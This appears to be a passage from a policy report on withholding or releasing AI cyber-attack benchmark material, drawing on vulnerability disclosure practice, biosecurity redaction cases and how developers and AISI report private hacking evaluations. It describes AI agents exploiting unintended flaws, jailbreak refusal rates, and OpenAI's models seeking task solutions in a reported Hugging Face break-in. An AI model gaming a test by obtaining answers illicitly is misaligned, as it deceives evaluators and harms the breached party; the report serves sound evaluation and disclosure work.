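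Arora, Telang and two colleagues tested the idea against patch data in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They found that disclosure made a manufacturer that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Manufacturers also responded faster to more serious flaws. This is fairly strong support for deadlines in ordinary software.

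The effect of a disclosure deadline depends on whether the manufacturer can produce a patch. If a programming mistake lets a message crash a programmable logic controller (PLC), engineers can correct the code, and a deadline may persuade their employer to give them the time. If the PLC was designed to obey every correctly formed message, they may have to add a way to verify the sender, change operators' software and keep everything compatible with older equipment. CERT/CC allows for this by extending its timetable when a fix requires changes to a standard.

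Competition may also put less pressure on manufacturers. A person can change browsers in an afternoon, but a utility with hundreds of controllers from one manufacturer will probably keep them for years, even after an embarrassing disclosure. Project Basecamp was an extreme test of public pressure, and Forescout was still finding insecure-by-design equipment a decade later.

That comparison is not a controlled experiment. Some manufacturers added better security to newer products, perhaps partly because of public criticism. A deadline could also produce useful advice quickly, which is partly what Dragos asks for, but it is much less likely to remove a design weakness from plants that already have the equipment. The prospect of faster repairs is therefore a good reason for a benchmark team to set a deadline for a newly found bug, but a poor reason to publish attacks that use a controller's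 ordinary functions.

### Benchmarks that already follow disclosure rules

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks, all built from flaws that developers had already patched in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. OpenAI's models sought the solutions to these tasks in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. If the tests reveal a previously unknown flaw or technique, the team will withhold the related material until there is a patch or 90 days have passed.

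The second rule matters because agents do not always use the flaw they were given, so a benchmark made entirely from patched flaws can still turn up a flaw that needs private reporting. GPT-5.5 reached the secret string in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached it in 226 and used the intended flaw in 157. In the other 159 successes across both models, the agents mostly took another route, often through a different flaw nearby. Some of these flaws may have been familiar problems in old software, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many were new.

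The patched-only rule works best when users update quickly. Chrome updates itself on most computers, so a fixed V8 flaw soon becomes much less useful to attackers. Linux runs inside some industrial equipment, where an old version may remain for years. Wang and colleagues require a fix from the original developers but don't require proof that it has reached every product. That is reasonable for a general software benchmark, but a team testing industrial equipment should find out how many plants still use the vulnerable version.

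By the time the *MobileCybench* paper appeared, app developers had confirmed 12 of the 23 flaws its team reported and patched seven of those. The public release includes paired vulnerable and fixed versions for five of the flaws, which were already public. The team plans to add the others as fixes ship, so each release would follow a fix that makes users safer, but a developer who never ships one could delay the release indefinitely.

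Someone could still rediscover the withheld flaws. The team published the vulnerable apps with 495 automatic checks, which test for effects such as an unauthorised change to a user's location. Each check shows which security rule an attack would break, but not how to break it. But the five agents tended to find the same flaws. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, and four flaws were found by all five agents. As with PLCBench, someone with a similar model may not need the withheld attacks.

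The strictest of these teams worked with flaws that nobody had fixed. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI agents attacked and repaired software in five private environments. Four involved real flaws that the team had investigated, and the fifth was a modified protocol built for the study. The team withheld the software, attack instructions, repairs and trajectories while disclosure was in progress. It also replaced the names of the weakness types with labels such as "Group 1", since a name might help an attacker work out where to look.

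Readers can recalculate the study's tables from the published outcomes and analysis scripts, but they cannot run the attacks or check whether the scoring was fair unless the team grants them access. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and invite researchers to apply. They also want to keep the solutions out of models' training data, and this reason for secrecy will remain after the manufacturers have fixed the flaws.

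| Benchmark | Flaws used | What ends the wait | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Known flaws with an official fix | A patch or 90 days, for new discoveries | Some products may not have received the fix |
| MobileCybench | Apps with newly found flaws, some unfixed | A patch for each flaw | Agents may find the withheld flaws again |
| Heldt and colleagues | Mostly real flaws, including unpatched ones | Disclosure, with continued protection against contamination | Outsiders need permission to check the tests |

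Experiments by Heldt and colleagues also raise doubt about using a patch as the signal for release. After an agent had stopped the original attack, another tested attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test periods, about 18%. The repairs were made by AI and some were unfinished, so manufacturers' patches may do much better, but Beresford's experience with Siemens shows that those can fail too. Before publishing an attack on a controller, a benchmark team should ask someone other than the manufacturer to test the patch against variations of that attack.

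The standard disclosure period can also change after a policy is written. ExploitGym refers to the "standard" 90-day window, which Google and Anthropic have both since decided to shorten. A benchmark team should therefore give a number of days and say whether the period starts when it finds the flaw, when it reports it or when the manufacturer replies.

### What a deadline can do for a benchmark

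A disclosure deadline suits a specific flaw that someone can fix. If an agent discovers a new way to crash a PLC during a benchmark run, the team should report it and remove the attack from any planned release. Once the manufacturer has advice, the team can tell operators how to protect themselves while keeping the working attack private longer. The worked example suggests the date for releasing that attack should depend on when plants shut down as well as on the patch.

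The team could also publish a cryptographic hash (a short string calculated from the full details) for its withheld trajectories or tasks, as Anthropic does for each finding. The hash does not reveal the details, but anyone who later receives them can recalculate it and confirm that nobody has changed them. This would not prove that an attack worked, but it would make it harder to alter the evidence after publishing the scores.

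No single manufacturer can patch a general attack skill. Suppose a suite teaches an agent to identify an unfamiliar controller, learn how the process it controls behaves and hold a tank at an unsafe level. That skill will be just as useful after a 90-day delay as it was on the first day. Waiting might help if plants replaced their controllers or restricted access to them in the meantime, but a date chosen in advance cannot ensure that they do. The same is true of CritBench's functions for changing device settings and of a large collection of training tasks.

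Many suites will contain both kinds of material. Suppose a suite has 20 water-plant tasks, three of which use a newly discovered bug and 17 of which use normal controller commands. A 90-day embargo on the whole suite would needlessly delay the harmless scoring code, and it would then release the general attack material even though the wait by itself had not made it safer to publish. The team should put the three tasks through coordinated disclosure and judge the other 17 by what they would let an attacker do. It can reconsider those 17 if plants become better protected or public models make the material redundant.

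## How the life sciences review and redact hazardous research

Biologists have long dealt with knowledge that, like a general attack skill, nobody can patch. When a paper explains how to make a virus spread more easily, there is no manufacturer to warn, and a vaccine may take years to develop. The life sciences have tried removing details from papers, reviewing projects before they start and, most recently, giving hazardous data to a custodian who controls access.

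### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people. By 2011, more than half of the few people known to have caught it had died, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The virus did not spread from person to person, but health officials feared that it would evolve to do so.

Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands altered an H5N1 virus, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin built a hybrid of H5N1 and the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the teams were looking for genetic changes that health officials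 could watch for in wild viruses.

The experiments showed that a virus carrying H5N1's surface protein could spread through the air between mammals, but not that the altered viruses would spread among people. None of the ferrets that caught one through the air died. Fouchier nevertheless called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

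The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice on the H5N1 papers. The board's 22 voting members and about two dozen advisers spent five and a half weeks on the review, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. NIH made the recommendation public on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).

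The board mainly worried that someone would use the methods to make a weapon. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board judged that the benefits to science and public health did not justify this risk. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board had a second fear: once the papers were out, other laboratories might take up the same viruses, and one of them could let a virus escape by accident. The board had no legal power over the journals, but both held the papers back.

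### Why the redaction plan failed

The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still get the methods, and NIH announced that the government was working on a secure way to provide them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, store the material, and send it to laboratories in many countries with different laws.

The countries where H5N1 was infecting people had one of the strongest claims to the information. On 30 December 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the research could undermine an agreement reached earlier that year, under which countries share flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. A country that supplied virus samples but could not read the results might stop supplying them. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, argued that public health depended on researchers having the full details (CIDRAP, *US government urges journals to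 omit details of two H5N1 studies*).

In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted about a year. A WHO meeting in February led 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries to write a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the NSABB to look at revised versions of both papers. The board met on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The government agreed in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

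One explanation for the reversal is the board's consensus that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Another comes from board member Ken Berns, who told *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job.

Both explanations are probably true. The new data did not reassure everyone, since six members voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. One of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, still thought the revised papers were "immediately and directly enabling", meaning readers could use them to repeat the work. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes his objections, including his fear of a laboratory accident.

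Berns's account is more useful for a benchmark team. A team that plans to share its attack records only with vetted researchers needs to have someone in place to vet them before it announces the plan. Otherwise it may find, as the NSABB did, that it can realistically only publish everything or share nothing.

The board also saw the papers only after both teams had done the experiments and Fouchier had announced his result. The teams had reached similar results by different methods at about the same time, so withholding the details might have delayed other groups but would probably not have stopped them.

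### The missing botulinum sequence

A smaller redaction went more smoothly. In October 2013, Barash and Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, described a bacterium from a baby with botulism in *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum That Produces Type B and Type H Botulinum Toxins*. It made what looked like the first new type of botulinum toxin in about 40 years, and existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against the toxin.

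Journals normally expect authors to put a new gene's sequence in a public database. In this case, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let the team publish its findings, including a companion paper on the gene, without the sequence. The plan was to release the sequence once there was an effective treatment.

The sequence remained unpublished for about 14 months. In December 2014 a team led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft genome of the strain that included the toxin gene. In 2015 Maslanka and colleagues, including scientists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

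This redaction was easier to carry out than the one proposed for the H5N1 papers because it removed one item, readers could follow the argument without it, and there was a clear condition for ending the secrecy. But the secrecy also made the claim harder to check, and later tests undermined the main reason for withholding the item. A benchmark team could make a similar mistake by withholding an attack that it believes works on a whole family of controllers when it works only on the one in the laboratory. Asking an outside expert to test the attack privately would reveal this early.

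### US policy from 2012 to 2025

In June 2007, the NSABB proposed a system for overseeing hazardous research. Successive governments had not formally responded when the H5N1 papers appeared in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The first policy followed within months, on the day the board met to reconsider the papers.

The policy covered "dual-use research of concern", which is life-science research whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. To qualify, a project had to involve one of 15 listed germs and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ more contagious or resistant to treatment. If a funding agency decided a project was of concern, it could agree on changes with the researchers, ask them to leave details out of their papers, or stop the funding.

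| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2012 | First dual-use policy | Federal agencies review the projects they fund |
| 24 September 2014 | Policy for institutions | Universities and other institutions must review projects too |
| 9 January 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Extra review before funding work that could create an enhanced pandemic germ |
| 6 May 2024 | Combined policy, due to take effect a year later | Longer list of germs and toxins, and one policy in place of the earlier ones |
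| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Pauses funding for potentially dangerous work and orders a new policy |
| 20 July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Bans federal funding for some work and creates a single national review body |

The 2024 policy covered two categories of research, risky experiments on listed germs and toxins and work that could make a germ more likely to cause a pandemic. Projects in the second category needed a higher level of government review. The policy increased the number of studies needing special review but was narrower than an earlier draft, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

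President Trump signed the executive order the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a germ new and more harmful properties. It gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to revise or replace the policy, but they took until 20 July 2026.

### How the 2026 policy works

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the list of germs with a test of risk. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could cause serious harm to society and it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating one that has died out. Federal agencies may not fund this research.

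Research that could potentially lead to one of the seven outcomes may go ahead after a review. Suppose a university team wants to study how a bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic:

1. The lead researcher compares the project with the definitions and certifies the result in writing.
2. If the project may be covered, the researcher and a university committee of at least five people weigh its risks and benefits before applying for money.
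3. If an agency is considering the proposal, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan can include cybersecurity measures and a warning to journals before the team submits a paper.
4. A national review body examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. An urgent case should take no more than 30.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the university committee checks the work at least once a year.

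If the team later realises that the work may be in the banned category, it must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The policy covers papers in much less detail. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, but it gives nobody the power to block one. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government's official summary, says that the policy is not meant to impede publication. The officials who fund an experiment therefore have most of the control, before there is anything to publish.

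The policy mostly exempts work done purely on a computer. A team may use AI to design a new virus, unless the work involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concern, but the policy applies if the team proposes to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to track the use of AI in biology.

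The system was not fully running in late 2026. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the review body and 17 November for the agencies' detailed guidance, although another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, until 16 January 2027. Projects already flagged as potentially dangerous must stay paused until the review body and the guidance are both in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still showed the NIH guidance as pending.

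### Slow, vague and easy to avoid

By September 2025, the deadlines in the executive order had passed with no new policy (Reason, 2025). The delay held up research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that these stayed paused after the new policy came out. Critics doubt that all of this work belonged in the same group as research on pandemic viruses, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

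Writing the rules took longer than reviewing individual projects. A benchmark team that reviews its own suite can avoid most of this delay. Even so, 90 days would be a long review in AI research, where a new test such as ExploitBench can stop being useful within months.

Vagueness is a more serious complaint because people on both sides of the debate make it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government means to discourage infectious disease research in general. Both comments appear in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology supports robust oversight in principle, but it also objects to the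 broad categories and expects the country to become less able to respond to outbreaks if such research stops (ASM, 2026).

The government uses broad definitions because a list of germs leaves out anything new. That is a fair point, but the wording could still be clearer. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus because it was more specific than its predecessors, but that he was disappointed the public would learn so little about the projects under review. The 2026 policy is more open, at least on paper, because it requires the national body to name its members and publish a yearly report.

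A benchmark team could combine the two approaches by listing the kinds of material that always need review, such as working attacks and data from real plants, and then asking whether anything else might help an attacker. The list would make the rule easy to follow, and the question would cover anything the list leaves out.

The third criticism is that researchers can avoid the system. The policy works through federal money, so a company that pays for its own experiments does not have to follow it. The government says it needs new legislation to close this gap. Institutions that receive federal money must report risky work even when others pay for it. The lead researcher also makes the first judgement about whether a project needs review, and has an interest in deciding that it does not.

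The penalties give researchers a reason to be honest. Breaking the rules can cost a researcher or institution its federal life-science funding for up to five years. The national body may also check up to 25% of the projects that researchers have declared harmless each year. If it used the full allowance and chose at random, someone who wrongly declared one project harmless every year for five years would have about a 76% chance of at least one check:

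1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

A check might still miss the problem, and the body could choose to do far fewer checks. But most academic biologists depend on public grants, so they have reason to take the threat of losing them seriously. The threat would matter much less to people who build industrial benchmarks, because no US funding rule of this kind applies to them and a security company such as Frenos can pay for its own tests.

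### Microsoft's protein data and IBBIS

A team led by Microsoft researchers found the kind of custodian that the NSABB had lacked. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tested the software that companies making DNA to order use to compare each order with known dangerous genes, so that they can refuse orders that match.

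The team used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants. A redesigned protein may still work even though its gene no longer looks like the original. The screening software missed many of the variants. The team privately told the software's developers about the problem, and after updates the software caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

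*Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the most hazardous data and code, which went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. *When AI Meets Biology* (Horvitz, 2025) describes the arrangement. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software that produced the variants. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality requirement.

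Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service going. Under the arrangement, IBBIS can loosen the restrictions if the material becomes less dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

This directly addresses the problem Berns described, but in a much easier case than H5N1. The people who most need the data are a fairly small group of screening developers and researchers, whereas any country with infected poultry could have claimed a need for the flu papers. It is also too early to know whether IBBIS makes good decisions or how long ordinary applicants have to wait.

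### Grading biological data by hazard

Another idea is to decide on access when researchers create data, before anyone writes a paper. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a proposal published in *Science* in February 2026, sets out five "Biosecurity Data Levels", numbered 0 to 4. Most biological data would be at level 0 and stay open. Higher levels would cover data that could teach an AI model what makes a virus dangerous, such as measurements of how particular genetic changes affect its spread. Controls on who can use the data and where would get stricter with each level.

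*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity, also discusses data separately from AI models and DNA screening.

The developers of Evo 2, a downloadable AI model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, then trained the model further on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it recovered some of the missing ability. Excluding data does little good if anyone can download the data and train the model on it, so controls on the data itself might be needed. Such controls could not withdraw the large amount of virus data that is already public.

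The proposal grades data partly by what a model could learn from it. A benchmark team could grade its simulated plants and scoring code the same way, as well as by what a human reader could do with each file.

### What a benchmark team could copy

Review before the work starts is probably the most valuable practice to copy. Before building anything, a team can decide whether to invent a plant or use a real utility's drawings, which controllers to attack, and where to store the trajectories. These choices are easy to make early on. Holding anything back is much harder once the team has run the tests, told colleagues about them and promised a paper.

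An early review cannot predict everything, since the most sensitive records in PLCBench did not exist until the agents had run. The duty to stop and report in the 2026 policy helps address this. ExploitGym's agents often succeeded by a route that its makers had not intended. An industrial team could agree in advance to pause the runs and call in a reviewer if an agent found an unintended route on a real controller.

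A benchmark team also needs a named custodian for whatever it withholds. Heldt and colleagues invite outside researchers to apply for access to their private tests. This arrangement can work well for a year or two, but students graduate, grants end and people stop answering emails. IBBIS has provisions for funding and a successor that are worth copying. No organisation seems to offer a similar service for industrial cyber benchmarks yet.

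Partial publication transfers well to AI benchmarks when readers can check the main claim without seeing the dangerous part. The Microsoft team could report how many variants the software missed without printing their sequences, and PLCBench can likewise publish the outcome of every attempt without the commands. Partial publication works less well when the withheld part is the evidence for the claim, as with the botulinum sequence. In that case, at least one independent group needs to see the withheld part.

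### What does not carry over to cyber benchmarks

A person who reads how to make a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory, materials and a lot of practice, and may need to buy DNA from a company that screens its orders. From 13 July 2027, researchers with US federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow national screening rules, according to Harvard Medical School's list. Software has no such checkpoint. Someone who downloads a working attack can copy it for free and try it the same day if they can reach the right kind of controller. This is a reason to be stricter with working attack code than biologists are with a written method.

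Cyber defenders are also far more numerous than flu laboratories. The United States alone has roughly 150,000 public water systems, and giving all of them restricted material would be close to publishing it. Suppose each approved recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The risk is about 18% with 20 recipients and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows quickly with the number of recipients for any similar figure.

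Most water utilities need a warning about vulnerable equipment, not a benchmark's attack records. The people who need the records are mainly equipment manufacturers, security companies and researchers who want to check the results. A custodian could manage a group of that size, but the group would have to include people outside the United States because the same controllers run plants worldwide.

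The worst outcomes also differ. A contagious virus spreads by itself and could kill millions of people, so a government might refuse to fund an experiment on one whatever the benefits. An attack that overfills one town's water tank does not spread to the next town. Some malicious software copies itself, but the attacker usually still has to understand each physical process to damage it. A complete ban on building industrial benchmarks would therefore be hard to justify by analogy with biology.

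Finally, cyber defenders can sometimes fix a weakness before anyone publishes it. The Microsoft case is the closest parallel, because the weakness was in software and the developers removed most of the danger by updating it. A benchmark team whose attacks rely on insecure-by-design controllers is in a position more like that of the H5N1 researchers, and will have to decide what to withhold without expecting a fix.

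## What AI developers and government institutes keep private and what they report

Most AI developers and government institutes that test models' hacking skills keep at least some of their tests private and publish scores with a description of the method. How well outsiders can judge a result therefore depends on that description.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for the upcoming GPT-6 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the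 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

OpenAI supports such ratings with public and private tests, including the two versions of ExploitBench on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 39.0%. It also has its own cyber jailbreak tests, which measure whether a model can be tricked into helping with forbidden requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

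Posting jailbreaks that still work would be unwise, but a refusal rate depends heavily on the requests used to measure it. If Astra was trained on similar requests, it could refuse nearly all of these and still be vulnerable to a new jailbreak. To interpret the improvement, a reader needs to know who wrote the requests, how many there were and whether Astra had trained on anything like them.

In a 2025 statement quoted in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic promised to release "key information" about its evaluations but not "sensitive details", which leaves Anthropic to decide what is sensitive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds a similar gap in another developer's promise to publish its evaluations while minimising "information hazards", meaning harm from the information itself. It recommends that the company set its criteria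 for redaction in advance. Otherwise, the company could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows why outsiders want more than a developer's own account of its model. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had to piece together the public evidence. Some evidence of this kind existed only because Anthropic had let other organisations, including Britain's AISI, test a model that the public could not use.

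Google DeepMind's framework sets a cyber threshold at which a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale", according to the Frontier Model Forum. An outsider would struggle to apply that wording to a benchmark score. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers' reports in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* and found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards in place. Google said the model refused more often than earlier ones but did not say how often. Customers could retrain two versions of Gemini 1.5 on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Google's reporting may have improved since.

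Bowen and colleagues want every developer to test its models both with and without safeguards. A low score with safeguards on could mean that the model lacks the ability to carry out an attack, or that it has the ability but refuses. In the second case, someone who gets round the safeguards could use the model for an attack. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave both kinds of result. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without stating the refusal rate, and Meta summarized its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in one sentence.

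### Who controls an outside evaluator's report

Developers also hire or invite outsiders to test their models. Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, withholds details of its tests for two reasons. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a test of long attacks on simulated organisations, with simulated employees for the model to deceive. The company publishes the method but keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and devices, so Irregular leaves out technical details of flaws that may still be unfixed.

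| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |

These totals contain no attack material, but they raise doubts about the test's difficulty ratings. Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so below the Elite level the ratings are evidently a poor guide to how these models will perform. This makes it hard to know how reassuring the zeros at the Elite level are, especially without knowing how many Elite challenges there were.

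In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Irregular says it shares only aggregate findings from its longer tests, but it promises to explain one challenge from its private collection in full. That sample would help an expert judge what the company means by a hard task, and Irregular would reveal only that one challenge.

An evaluator may also have to negotiate over its conclusions. METR avoided this in its Frontier Risk Report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. It also proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

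A statement about whether redactions affect the conclusion would be useful in any report on a private test. For example, an evaluator could write that a company had removed the names of two controllers and that including them would not change the conclusion. Readers would then know how much the redaction mattered without learning the names.

### AISI's first two ranges

Government institutes have less commercial reason to make a model look good. AISI built two ranges for its early multi-step tests. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. Cooling Tower is the seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

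AISI's first paper on the ranges compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, gives results for nine models attacking the company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI also reports how many times it ran each model and how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each run could use.

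| Models | Runs with up to 10 million tokens | Runs with up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 each | 10 each |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 each | 5 each |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 each | None |

In the seven-model study, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at the lower limit and about 16 at the higher one. An attacker can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill. The Decoder reports that older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest ones keep making rapid progress beyond a million tokens.

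Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It was still improving when it reached the limit. Reporting only that a model failed an industrial test would therefore be nearly meaningless, because the tester might have stopped too soon.

Models did much worse on Cooling Tower. In the seven-model study, the best ones completed between one and two of the seven steps on average. Mythos Preview could not finish it either, but AISI explained that the model got stuck in the part of the range made up of office computers, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. If AISI had published only the failure, a utility might have concluded that its controllers were safe from Mythos Preview.

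A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. It also completed The Last Ones, the company network, in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, according to the AISI announcement quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Because AISI reports the number of attempts, readers can calculate that two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large on The Last Ones about 37% of the time by chance. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress than the doubling on The Last Ones.

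AISI also reports that, in April, neither of its ranges had active defenders or a penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

For some comparisons, AISI uses a test that others can run too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from the public ExploitBench for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's US counterpart at the standards agency NIST. The two institutes report each score with a 95% confidence interval.

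### What AISI disclosed about Zero Energy

By December 2026 AISI had a much harder range, called Zero Energy. It simulates the office network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not a power company as the name suggests. Its results provide no direct evidence about PLCs, but the range is still relevant to infrastructure because an intruder often has to get through an office network to reach a plant.

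AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute describes the aim as finding out whether models can discover a way through a network in which nobody has deliberately left one. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out much of what the accompanying technical report contains:

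- the layout: three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate, management and research use;
- the defences, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators;
- the starting point: a computer on the network, without a password for any of the company's systems;
- the goal: to obtain the stored form of the research administrator's password;
- the instructions: the goal and nothing else.

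AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could get them to do.

| Model | Outcome | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | None | None |

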